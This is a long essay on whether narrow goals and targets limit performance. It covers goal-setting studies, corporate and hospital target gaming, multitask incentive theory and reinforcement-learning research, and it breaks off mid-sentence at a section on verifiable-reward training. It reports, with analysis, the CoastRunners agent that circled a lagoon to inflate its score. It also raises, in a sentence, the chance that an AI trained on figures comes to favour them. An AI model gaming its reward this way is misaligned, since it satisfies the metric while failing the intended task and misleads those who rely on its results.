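The theory applies only when people are committed to the goal, are able to reach it, have no conflicting goals, and get feedback on how they are doing. Under those conditions, Locke and Latham claim that performance rises in a straight line as the goal gets harder.

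A goal affects performance partly through effort and persistence, and partly by drawing people's attention towards whatever helps with it and away from everything else. But it can also make people more inventive. *Learning versus performance goals* (Seijts and Latham, 2005) describes unionised truck drivers at Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, who were given a hard target for the number of daily trips from the logging site to the mill. The drivers began using their radios to coordinate, so that a truck would always be at the site when logs were ready to load.

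The drivers had one number to raise and changed their methods to raise it, much as Yudkowsky would expect of a paperclip machine. However, they had nothing difficult to learn. They already knew how to drive, where the mill was and how to use a radio, and the target gave them a reason to combine this knowledge.

### The case against targets

*Goals gone wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) accepts that specific, hard goals raise performance but argues that researchers have overstated the benefits and largely ignored the harm. It compares goal-setting to a prescription drug, which needs careful dosing and supervision, and supplies a warning label for managers. The side effects it lists include neglect of whatever the goal leaves out, excessive risk-taking, cheating, less learning and less interest in the work for its own sake.

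"Goals Gone Wild" takes many of its examples from corporate history. In the early 1990s Sears gave its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and the staff overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. Ford wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and was ready for 1970. Managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the resulting car, the Pinto, could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Enron, an energy trading company, paid its executives large bonuses for meeting revenue targets, which they met while the company headed for collapse.

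In all three cases people were good at reaching the target, but something it left out suffered, which for Enron included profit. New York taxi drivers are one of the few examples of people who arguably do badly by their own standard. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a 1997 study which suggested that drivers aim for a fixed daily income, reach it early on rainy days and go home just when fares are easiest to find. They would earn more by working longer on good days and stopping early on bad ones. But the economist Henry Farber later analysed several years of New York trip records and found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more, and that they did not earn more in the rain.

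An experiment by Barry Staw and Richard Boettger (1990) gives firmer evidence of neglect. They asked students to proofread a paragraph, supposedly for a brochure promoting their business college, that contained both grammatical mistakes and blatant errors of content. They told some students to correct the grammar, some to correct the content, and others just to do their best. The students without a specific goal were more likely to fix both kinds of error.

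The college needed a brochure that was correct in every way, so the specific goals failed by its standard. But a student who was told to fix the grammar and left a grammatical but false statement unchanged had followed the instruction. The experiment shows that people given a narrow instruction will leave an obvious problem uncorrected, but not that the instruction made them worse at grammar.

### One word short

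*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) describes an experiment in which people could cheat. In each of seven rounds, 154 students had one minute to make words from seven letters. One group was told to do their best. A second had a goal of nine words a round, which only about a tenth of people in a pilot study could manage. The third had the same goal and earned $2 each time they reached it.

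The students then checked their own work against a dictionary and reported whether they had made nine valid words in each round. Those in the paid group took their earnings from an envelope of dollar bills and returned the rest. They put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes, so it looked as if nobody could compare the two. But each student had received a unique set of letters in a final round, which let the experimenters match the papers without learning anyone's name.

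| | Do your best | Goal of nine | Goal of nine, with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Rounds with nine or more valid words | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Rounds in which students claimed nine or more | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Overstatements when a student had exactly eight words | 15% | 34% | 48% |

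Most students were honest. Among those who weren't, only one took unearned money for a round without also claiming to have earned it, and the amount was one dollar. Students with a goal tended to lie when they only had to exaggerate a little. Those who sometimes overstated their results and sometimes told the truth had made an average of 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rounds they reported honestly. Pay made no statistically significant difference to the cheating, so missing a goal seems to have been enough on its own to tempt some of them.

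The real counts let us estimate how much of the improvement was genuine, which nobody could do for the English ambulance figures. By the students' own reports, the share of rounds in which they reached nine words was 19.8 percentage points higher for the paid students than for those who were doing their best. The true difference was 12.3 points, so more than a third of the apparent gain was false. This estimate is rough, because the groups' average word counts did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Schweitzer and colleagues suspect that extra effort could make little difference within the one-minute limit.

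### The argument over the evidence

Locke and Latham replied in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They complained that their critics relied on anecdotes from the news, and told them to stop acting as "reporters with an axe to grind". They also pointed out that they had been among the first to warn of the dangers of goals. They accepted the result on cheating but asked whether it was typical.

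*On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* replied that harm from goal setting seemed rare because hardly anybody had looked for it. Most goal-setting experiments use simple tasks and measure only the output that the goal refers to. They give people no chance to cheat and nothing important to neglect. The paper compared the early evidence of harm to the first reports of heart attacks among people taking Vioxx, an arthritis drug that had done well in trials and was later found to cause them. Those reports did not prove that the drug was responsible, but they were a good reason to investigate.

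In 2002 General Motors had 28.2 per cent of the American market for cars and light trucks, and its executives wore lapel pins with the number 29 on them. To reach its target of 29 per cent, the company expanded interest-free loans and no-deposit deals, and lost money on the vehicles it sold. It had still not reached 29 per cent when it went bankrupt in 2009.

The critics are right that five hundred experiments measuring only the targeted output can't show much about what happens to everything else. But Locke and Latham are right to distrust the anecdotes. Nearly every large company sets targets, so there will be a target somewhere in the history of nearly every corporate disaster and nearly every success. General Motors also had expensive pension obligations and strong Japanese competitors, and it might have gone bankrupt without the pins.

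The two sides disagree less about self-limitation than they seem to. Neither claims that a hard target usually reduces the thing it measures, though both recognise that it can when people don't yet know how to do the task.

### When people still have to learn

In 1989 the psychologists Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman tested people on an air traffic control simulation. Novices given a specific, high target did worse than novices told to do their best. The psychologists argued that this was because learning a complicated task takes up most of a person's attention, and watching one's score uses up some of what is left.

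In *The Effect of Learning versus Outcome Goals*, Winters and Latham (1996) compared a target for results with a *learning goal*, which asks people to find a certain number of good ways to do the task. People with a target for results correctly completed more schedules than people told to do their best when the task was simple, but people with a learning goal did best when it was complex.

Seijts and colleagues tried the same comparison in a business game. They had 170 final-year business students each run a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds, each representing a year. Every company started with 7 per cent of the market. In each round the students could change their prices, advertising, borrowing, alliances and much else, and they could buy reports on customers and technology for $25,000 each. After the eighth year the government deregulated the industry, and previously successful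 strategies became less effective.

Seijts and Latham report on three groups of students who played a game with different goals. One group had a target of 21 per cent of the market, another had the learning goal of identifying and implementing at least six strategies for increasing market share, and a third just had to do its best. The group with the learning goal ended up with almost twice the market share of the group with the 21 per cent target, which did not do significantly better than the group doing its best. Students with the learning goal also searched for more information and grew more confident that they could master the game, and both helped to explain their results.

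In this case, focusing on the result limited people on the measure they were pursuing. An ideally rational student would have worked out that reaching 21 per cent required finding better strategies, and would have bought the reports. The same calculation leads a paperclip agent to test an unfamiliar machine. The students with the target mostly didn't make this calculation, or made it badly, which supports the view that a narrow goal can hurt a limited agent even when it wouldn't hurt an ideal one.

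The comparison was not entirely fair, because telling students to find six strategies also suggested that there were probably several worth finding. The group with the market-share target had to guess this, so some of the strategy group's advantage may have come from the hint rather than from where the students directed their attention.

Learning goals lead people who already know how to do a job to waste time looking for new ways to do it, so Seijts and Latham recommend switching to a target for results once people have learned the task. Real firms have difficulty knowing when to switch, because deregulation or a new competitor can suddenly turn experts back into novices. March's model showed a similar danger for organisations whose members agree too soon. *How To Motivate Employee Performance Without Motivating Unethicality*, a Science Trends article by researchers who compared the two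 kinds of goal, suggests that learning goals may also tempt people less to cheat.

### Two tasks and one bonus

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how a bonus can do damage even if the worker is honest, competent and highly responsive to pay. They wanted to understand why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have a good, objective measure of output and could easily attach a bonus to it.

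In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some of them better than others. The worker has limited time and energy, so effort on one task makes effort on another harder. A bonus for the measured task makes the worker try harder overall, but it also pulls effort away from the unmeasured tasks. If those tasks matter enough, the employer does better by paying no bonus. One of their examples is a teacher who is paid according to test scores and stops spending time on curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't cover.

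A simplified example shows the effect in numbers. Suppose a worker spends *m* hours on a measured task and *u* hours on an unmeasured one, and the value to the employer is

value = 2√(*m* × *u*)

The formula means that the employer needs both tasks. If either gets no time at all, the value is zero. Without a bonus, the worker puts in ten hours out of habit and professional pride and splits them evenly, which gives a value of 2√25, or 10. Then the employer offers a bonus for the measured task, and the worker's day grows to 14 hours. What happens next depends on the split:

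| Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Total hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 7 | 14 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 14 | 12.6 |
| 12 | 2 | 14 | 9.8 |
| 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

When the worker spends 12 hours on the measured task and 2 on the unmeasured one, they work 40 per cent more hours than before but produce slightly less, and the employer must also pay the bonus. The scheme looks very successful by the measure used to set the bonus, because hours on the measured task have more than doubled. Another hour on the unmeasured task would add about six times as much value as another hour on the measured one, but the worker has no financial reason to spend it there.

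The bonus does harm only if it badly distorts how the hours are split. With 14 hours in total, the value stays above 10 as long as the unmeasured task gets more than about 2.1 of them. How far the split moves depends on the worker. Someone who takes pride in the unmeasured task will keep spending time on it, while someone who doesn't care how the hours are divided will, for even a penny, move all of them to the measured task.

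A target can also correct a bad split of time between tasks. Suppose the worker had been spending 2 hours on the measured task and 8 on the other, for a value of 8. A target that moved the worker to 5 hours on each would raise the value to 10 with no extra hours. So before condemning a narrow target, we need to know whether people were neglecting the measured task before the target was set.

Holmström and Milgrom also proposed dividing up jobs. If one employee does the easily measured work and another does the rest, the employer can pay the first a bonus without drawing the second away from their work. Narrow goals may therefore work better in an organisation than in a single person, provided that somebody looks after what each goal leaves out.

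### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2000 a patient in England could wait 18 months for a planned operation. The government set a maximum wait and steadily shortened it, aiming for six months by the end of 2005. It published ratings for every hospital trust, and managers of trusts that did badly could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood, who documented the gaming of the ambulance targets, called this regime "targets and terror".

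Patients in accident and emergency departments were supposed to wait no more than four hours. The recorded share who stayed longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by early 2004.

Bevan and Hood collected evidence that hospitals had cheated or moved the problem elsewhere. Auditors found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients. Some hospitals kept patients in queues of ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of admission. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't count. As a result, 25 patients lost vision over two years.

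These cases don't show whether waiting times really fell for most people. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), Carol Propper, Matt Sutton and colleagues tested this by comparing how waiting times changed in England and Scotland. Scotland has a similar tax-funded health service but did not adopt England's regime of published ratings and threats to managers. They also checked whether, within England, the hospitals under most pressure improved most.

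Waiting times in England fell because of the targets. Propper and colleagues found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored care, or that patients were less healthy when they left. They could only examine recorded care, so harm like that in Bristol might not have shown up. But if hospitals had widely sacrificed other patients to meet the targets, some of the damage should have been visible.

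So the hospitals did well on the target and, on the whole, by the public's standard too. Under the multitask model, this may be because hospitals had probably been spending too little effort on waiting times, which had been long for years, so a push in that direction improved the balance. Patients also value a shorter wait in itself. And although hospitals could easily falsify the date on which a patient asked for a hip operation, they could not easily fake the operation.

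### Account quotas at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, wanted each customer household to hold eight of its products. Managers pressed branch staff hard to meet quotas for new accounts, and many employees opened accounts and ordered credit cards for customers who had not asked for them.

In September 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for household finance, published Wells Fargo's own estimates of how many accounts its employees had opened without clear permission. They had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and submitted about 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised. The bank had dismissed roughly 5,300 people over these practices. A year later, the bank extended its review to cover 2009 to 2016 and raised the number of suspect accounts to 3.5 million.

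The accounts earned the bank little. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts in the first estimate had incurred roughly $2 million in fees, and the credit cards had produced another $400,000. The penalties in 2016 came to $185 million, more than 70 times as much. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. The Federal Reserve also barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, and kept that limit in place until June 2025.

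The branches were extremely effective at increasing the number of accounts, which was supposed to predict profit. But the fake accounts were worth almost nothing to the bank and cost it billions. The quotas may also have produced many genuine sales, and the story of ever-closer customer relationships probably helped the share price for years, so we can't say how the policy as a whole affected the bank's profits.

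The number of bank accounts opened is a much worse proxy than the number of operations performed. An employee can open an account in minutes without the customer, and an account that nobody uses has no value. English hospitals had to treat patients to make most of their progress towards the target, whereas a Wells Fargo employee who had run out of willing customers could keep opening accounts. For employees who would lose their jobs if they missed the quota, this was an effective way to stay employed until the end of the month.

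### The argument for a single objective

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), however, the economist Michael Jensen argued that a firm needs exactly one objective, and that giving it several amounts to giving it none.

Suppose a board tells its managers to increase both profit and market share, and a price cut would gain three points of market share but reduce profit by $10 million. To decide whether to make the cut, the managers need to know how much profit a point of market share is worth. If the board says $4 million, the cut is worthwhile, because the three points are worth $12 million. But the board has then given its managers a single objective, which is profit plus $4 million for every point of market share. If the board doesn't name a figure, the managers can justify either decision, and nobody can hold them to account for it.

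Jensen proposed that managers maximise the long-run total value of the firm, including its debt as well as its shares. He accepted that they can't increase that value for long while mistreating customers, employees or suppliers. He wanted managers to consider all of these groups, and to weigh their interests on a common scale so that they could tell when a gain to one group was worth a loss to another.

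This partly answers Pinker, who regards balancing goals as the essence of intelligence. To balance goals consistently, an agent needs some way of comparing them, and an agent that has one is in effect maximising a single objective. That objective need not be narrow, and Jensen gives a good argument for having a single objective but none for making it narrow. Long-run value is a single number that depends on nearly everything a firm does, whereas the number of new accounts depends on one activity in the branches.

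He also criticised targets. In the same year, as Schweitzer and colleagues note, he wrote that cheating to earn bonuses had become so common that companies expected it, and he gave examples of firms that shipped unfinished products to reach their sales goals. He blamed the sudden jump in pay at the target and recommended bonuses that rise steadily with results. In the word game, a student with eight words gained $2 by inventing a ninth. If the experimenters had paid 22 cents a word instead, nine words would still have earned about $2, but the invented one would have added only 22 cents.

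A board could arguably avoid putting a price on everything by telling its managers to raise profits without breaking the law or selling cars that catch fire. Such limits are easier to state than a complete set of prices, and people can often tell when somebody has broken one. Jensen's logic still applies when two limits conflict, or when managers must decide how much to spend on avoiding a small risk of breaking one.

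The bigger problem is that nobody can directly observe a firm's long-run value in the present. Its share price is a proxy, and Enron's was high until shortly before the company collapsed. A bank's branch employee knows even less about how one more conversation with a customer will affect the bank's value in 20 years. Senior managers therefore break the objective into smaller targets, and each target creates its own version of the multitask problem.

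Much of the trouble in these cases comes from that division of labour. The executives of Wells Fargo wanted profit and the branch staff wanted to stay employed, so the staff had a reason to supply false numbers to the executives. A single machine that wanted profit would have no more use for false numbers than the paperclip machine has for a false count. It might still face the bank's difficulty if it handed work to other agents and judged them by their figures, or if its own training had rewarded the figures all along. (Researchers have begun to put AI agents in charge of small businesses with profit as the only objective.)

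## Whether one narrow reward can teach broad skill

The argument that having a single goal doesn't make an agent less competent mostly assumes the agent is already capable. A paperclip machine that can already plan will work out that it needs metallurgy. But a program that starts with no skills has to learn them, and if its only feedback is a count of paperclips, it might never learn enough to plan anything. Researchers can test this by training agents from scratch in games and simulators.

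### The claim that reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising one reward in a rich enough world would produce perception, planning, language, social skill, and most or all of the other abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger has to recognise good nuts, choose where to bury them, remember where they are, and mislead other squirrels about their location. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to tell dirty plates from clean ones, and might learn to persuade children to make less mess.

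On this account, agents become skilful because their environments require it, and the choice of reward matters much less. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or number of offspring would need roughly the same abilities. This resembles instrumental convergence, but it concerns what an agent will learn rather than what it will seek.

Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go with only one reward, given at the end of each game: +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero learned all of them from this one reward, and the same method produced different skills in chess and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. However, Go suits this approach unusually well because AlphaZero could play against itself. One side won however badly both played, so the program always had some successes to learn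 from.

The hypothesis is hard to test because it is about what a *good* learner would do. If an agent fails to develop some ability, Silver and colleagues can blame the algorithm, since they allow that a good learner may need algorithms nobody has discovered. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim so vague as to be almost meaningless and said its proponents repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. This criticism is reasonable for language and social skill, but unfair to the Go example.

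Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation. They deny that one number can capture everything an intelligent agent has to balance. Suppose the kitchen robot can work in three ways, which earn these scores for speed and cleanliness:

| | Speed | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 | 0 |
| Scrub | 0 | 10 |
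| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the robot will never compromise, even though many owners would prefer that it did. Whatever the weights, either rushing or scrubbing earns at least 5, while compromising earns 4.

This is a good objection to weighted averages, but a different single number would avoid it. If the reward were the *lower* of the two scores, compromising would earn 4 and the alternatives would earn nothing. Vamplew and colleagues point out that some preferences can't be represented by any single number, such as a rule that no gain in speed justifies any loss of safety. But few real agents need to follow such a rule exactly.

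Their argument about adaptation matters more for competence. An agent that has only observed one reward has no basis for changing its behaviour if the reward changes. They recommend that an agent learn about goals it might have later while pursuing its current one. They also observe that animals have many drives that work on different timescales. Pain requires an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Evolution selects only for reproduction, but it produced animals that want food, water, company and sex.

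Even a machine whose final goal never changes would need this flexibility. A paperclip machine trained only to bend wire would struggle when it needed to buy more wire.

### When the reward teaches nothing

A *sparse* reward is one that an agent rarely receives. Suppose an agent has to make ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, and receives a reward only at the end. If it chooses at random, it will succeed about once in a million (4¹⁰) attempts. Until then every attempt earns zero, so the rewards provide no basis for reinforcing one attempt over another. The agent may therefore learn nothing even if its goal is clear.

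The usual remedy is to add smaller rewards along the way, which can teach the agent the wrong thing. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The agent's reward was the game score, which comes from hitting targets along the route, although most people would say the aim is to finish quickly. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

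The boat was very good at what its reward measured and useless at racing, so it doesn't show that a narrow goal is self-limiting, but it is a problem for the idea that the choice of reward hardly matters. A racing game seems to require steering, overtaking and a sense of the course. In this one, a well-timed circle was an easier way to score, so that was all the boat had to learn. An agent learns broad skills from a rich world only if it can't get its reward without them.

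DeepMind (2020) used the same boat to illustrate a known condition for adding rewards safely. The extra rewards must depend only on how good each position is, so that an agent gains by reaching a better position and loses the same amount by leaving it. Designers could, for example, award a point for every metre the boat moves towards the finishing line and deduct one for every metre it moves away. A lap of the lagoon would earn no net points. Such rewards don't change which strategy is best, but they can lead an agent that is still learning into a dead end.

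### Searching for the goal and searching for novelty

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) used simulated robots in mazes to study dead ends. They call a problem *deceptive* if moving towards the objective leads the search astray. In a Chinese finger trap, for example, pulling your fingers apart tightens the trap, and you have to push them together to get free.

A small neural network controlled each robot, which could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm tested the robots, then copied and altered the highest scorers. In one version, a robot's score depended on how close to the goal it finished. In another, the score depended instead on novelty, measured as the average distance between the robot's finishing point and the nearest finishing points of other robots, including an archive of earlier ones. A third version assigned scores at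 random. Each run had up to 250,000 tests to produce a robot that reached the goal.

| | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Score for novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

In the medium maze, searching for novelty and rewarding closeness to the goal both always succeeded, but searching for novelty took about 18,000 tests on average and rewarding closeness about 56,000. In the hard maze, robots had to move well away from the goal before they could reach it. Rewarding closeness did no better there than choosing at random, because the algorithm kept breeding from robots that had stopped in a dead end near the goal. Searching for novelty worked because once many robots had finished in the dead end, finishing there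 again was no longer rewarded.

Woolley (2012), a dissertation from the same university, argues that the stepping stones to an objective often don't resemble it. Deutsch's example of uranium is similar, since nobody looking for things that resemble a power station would have started with an unusual metal.

These results are strong evidence against steering by a crude measure of progress, but weaker evidence against having one goal. Straight-line distance is a poor proxy for how far a robot still has to travel, and a score based on the length of the route through the maze would not have rewarded robots for heading into dead ends. The algorithm also couldn't plan, whereas an agent that understood mazes would back out of a dead end because it wanted to reach the goal. Lehman and Stanley themselves wanted robots that could solve the maze, and they used novelty to get them.

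Novelty is also a single number, so the robots that maximised it had as narrow an aim as those that maximised closeness, yet they learned to navigate. But novelty failed almost as badly as closeness when Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, because robots could then score well by wandering into the empty space outside.

### One hard goal, many skills

For years, the usual way to train an agent for a hard goal was to give it a range of easier ones first. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, found that an agent could do better without them. They used *contrastive reinforcement learning*, in which the agent learns by telling apart what did and didn't follow from its actions:

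1. The agent receives one observation of the finished task, such as a block lying in the correct bin, and tries to bring it about. The program records the attempt.
2. The program picks a moment from its records, including the action the agent took, and pairs it with a state from later in the same attempt. It also makes false pairs by matching that moment with states that followed other moments.
3. One neural network turns the moment and action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the later state. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the pair a score. Training adjusts the networks so that true pairs score higher than false ones.
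4. The score then indicates how likely an action is to lead to a particular state, compared with how often the agent ends up there anyway. A further network, the *actor*, learns to choose actions with high scores. It practises on many of the recorded states, as if each had been the goal.
5. The agent tries again for the original goal, and the cycle repeats.

In the third step, training tries to increase this fraction for each true pair:

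e^(score of the true pair) / sum of e^(score) over the true and false pairs

If the true pair scores 2 and three false pairs score 0, the fraction is about 0.71. It approaches 1 as the networks get better at recognising what really followed.

This avoids the problem of sparse rewards, because even when an attempt comes nowhere near the goal, the agent still learns how to reach the places it did visit. It needs no reward, demonstrations, intermediate goals or measure of its distance from the goal.

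Liu and colleagues gave the agent four tasks. In three of them, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block between bins, or insert a peg in a hole. In the fourth, a moving point had to get through a spiral maze. A program acting at random never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task or 400,000 at the maze. The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of about 3,200 attempts with the lid, 9,300 with the block, 15,900 with the peg and 11,700 in the maze.

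In the arm tasks, the agent learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up and direct it. These skills appeared well before the first success. It also did things that looked like play, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over. Once it was succeeding regularly, it explored less. Later it learned to recover from mistakes, for example by bending down to pick up a dropped peg. Agents from different training runs learned different methods. In the block task, one agent pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across, while another lifted it and dropped it gently.

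For comparison, Liu and colleagues used the same method to train agents on human-designed goals ranging from easy to hard. The agents trained on the single hard goal succeeded considerably more often on all four tasks. They also did better in three of four tests in which the experimenters shifted the object by up to five centimetres along each axis.

However, while the agent tried to reach only one goal, its actor still practised on many, and it did worse when Liu and colleagues trained it on the hard goal alone. Pursuing one goal while learning about many is much what Vamplew and colleagues recommend, and the agent did so without a second reward. The algorithm also mattered. Other learning methods rarely reached the goal when they pursued it directly, even with a reward designed to guide them. Contrastive learning itself became less effective when it used one network to evaluate the moment,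 action and goal together instead of comparing two lists.

The skills were also broad only for a robot arm working at a table. None of the tasks required language or understanding anyone else.

### Why the agent explores

Liu and colleagues couldn't explain why the method worked. The agent's scores for the goal should be meaningless until it has reached that goal, and the program contains no instruction to explore.

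Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, trace the agent's exploration to changes in the lists of numbers. At the start of training, the lists for all states are nearly the same, so every state looks like the goal. What the lists share doesn't help distinguish states, so training gradually removes it from the lists for states the agent visits. Those states then look less like the goal, and the agent heads for places that still resemble it, mostly ones it hasn't visited. Someone looking for lost keys does something similar by ruling out each room they search. Once the agent reaches the goal, the states along the successful route become more like the goal, and the agent starts to repeat that route.

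So the agent's estimates of where the goal might be drive its exploration, without a separate curiosity mechanism. The same pattern appeared when Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the neural networks with a table of lists for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. When they stored a single similarity figure for each pair of states instead of a list, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. In a four-room maze, an agent that pursued randomly chosen goals failed to explore properly because the places it visited most often continued to look like the goal.

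The mechanism has a cost. The agent is really steering towards states that look like the goal, and resemblance is a proxy. When Bastankhah and colleagues altered one patch of the maze so that it looked like the goal, the agent often made a detour there even on trips that ended at the real goal. That is a small loss by the agent's own standard, caused by a mistaken belief and not by having one goal. (They also studied only tasks that consist of reaching a state, and they have not proved how quickly the method learns.)

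### What later work added

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) trained a team of agents to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II with one shared goal, such as a state in which all their opponents were dead. On four tasks, its method was the only one to win at all, although the others received a reward for the same outcome. On a fifth, it won almost three times as often. The agents learned to coordinate and take on different roles, which gives some support to Silver and colleagues' prediction about social skill. But every agent on the team ran the same network and had the same goal, and a squirrel needs more than the ability to cooperate with such teammates to bluff a rival.

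*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) also reports that contrastive learning performed 2 to 50 times better with networks much deeper than researchers normally use, and that the agents behaved in new ways. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026), a version of the method that used no reward matched or beat a standard reward-based one on 12 of 18 tasks. Intermediate goals can still be useful. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents explored some sparse-reward tasks more efficiently when the program set subgoals based on what the agent had learned so far.

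Contrastive agents may also fall over soon after reaching the goal. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, traced this to how the method chooses its true pairs. For example, two actions might both take a walking robot to its goal, but the robot falls within 10 steps after one and stays up for 200 after the other. The standard method learns which states followed each action but ignores how long the robot stayed up, so it can rate the two actions equally.

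Li and colleagues corrected this with the chance that a randomly chosen future moment comes before the fall. If *L* is the number of steps the robot stays up, and later moments count for slightly less, that chance is

1 − 0.99^*L*

This chance is about 10 per cent for the robot that falls after 10 steps and 87 per cent for the one that lasts 200. The corrected method estimates it for each action and takes it into account when choosing. Average time at the goal rose in all 12 tasks where robots could fall, crash or stumble into a hazard, though in some only slightly. It rose from 277 to 684 steps out of 1,000 for a four-legged robot crossing open ground, and from 22 to 266 for a humanoid robot on the same kind of task. The share of attempts in which the robot reached the goal at least once went up in seven tasks and down in five.

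The uncorrected robots failed at their own goal, which was to spend as much time as possible at the target. Li and colleagues fixed this by correcting an error in how the robots evaluated their options, without adding a separate goal of surviving. The robots then favored staying upright, because a fallen robot can't be at the target. The instrumental convergence argument predicts this result, but the earlier failure shows that a learning method can overlook even an obvious instrumental goal.

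### Varied goals and varied worlds

Contrastive learning also needs the goal to be a particular state. That works for putting a block in a bin, but many states would satisfy "wash the dishes", and the method doesn't handle such goals naturally. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) uses Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for every attempt. It defines 512 goals, from standing next to a tree to crafting a diamond pickaxe.

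The agent pursued one goal at a time but used everything that happened to learn about all 512. Similarly, someone walking to the supermarket can learn how to get to the dentist. On the full game, the agent clearly outperformed agents that learned only about the goal they were pursuing. Most of those agents' attempts failed and taught them little. On a simpler version with 136 goals, an ordinary agent did fairly well.

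The network often did worse on the easy goals because it had to work out what to do for all 512 goals at once, even though it would act on only one. Matthews and colleagues therefore added a second network that concentrated on the current goal and learned from the first. In one test, the goal was to collect a piece of coal, which the ordinary version of the agent never managed. The broad network learned to do it early but badly, and the focused network learned from its occasional successes. The pair did best overall, which suggests that concentrating on one goal helps an agent to act, but that the agent should learn about other goals too.

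An agent might also learn broad skills from varied surroundings, however many goals it has. Silver and colleagues lean towards this view when they play down the choice of reward. Lehman and Stanley's experiment shows how much surroundings can matter. Removing two walls to open the maze cut the success rate from 98 per cent to 5 per cent, although the goal, the robots and the search for novelty stayed the same. But the open maze allowed more kinds of behaviour than the closed one, so variety seems to help only when coping with it takes skill.

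Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI ran a more direct test in 2018 with CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is for reaching a coin. They trained agents on different numbers of computer-generated levels, from 100 to 16,000, then tested them on levels they had never seen. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on the new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and the gap narrowed as the number of training levels grew. The goal was the same throughout, so the difference must have come from the variety of levels.

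That experiment shows that a single reward can teach a skill that carries over to new places, provided the agent has practised in enough different places. It doesn't show that varied surroundings matter more than varied goals, because every agent had the same goal. Craftax has both new worlds and hundreds of goals, and Matthews and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two. To compare them, someone would have to train agents on every combination of few or many goals and few or many worlds, with equal practice for each, and then test them all on tasks none had seen.

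## Whether training on checkable answers narrows language models

The simulated robots had no skills to lose when their training began, but a language model already has many abilities before it is trained on a narrow reward, and the training might take some of them away. Researchers have studied this mainly with mathematics and computer code, where a program can check the answers.

### How the training works

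In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its reasoning. An automatic checker scores each answer 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong, ignoring the reasoning. For code, the checker runs the program against a set of tests. Training then makes the model more likely to write the answers that scored 1.

A common procedure, called GRPO, judges each answer against the others in its group:

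advantage = (score − average score in the group) / standard deviation of the scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer out of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6, and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

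### Counting more than one attempt

Developers usually report how often a model is right on a single attempt. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

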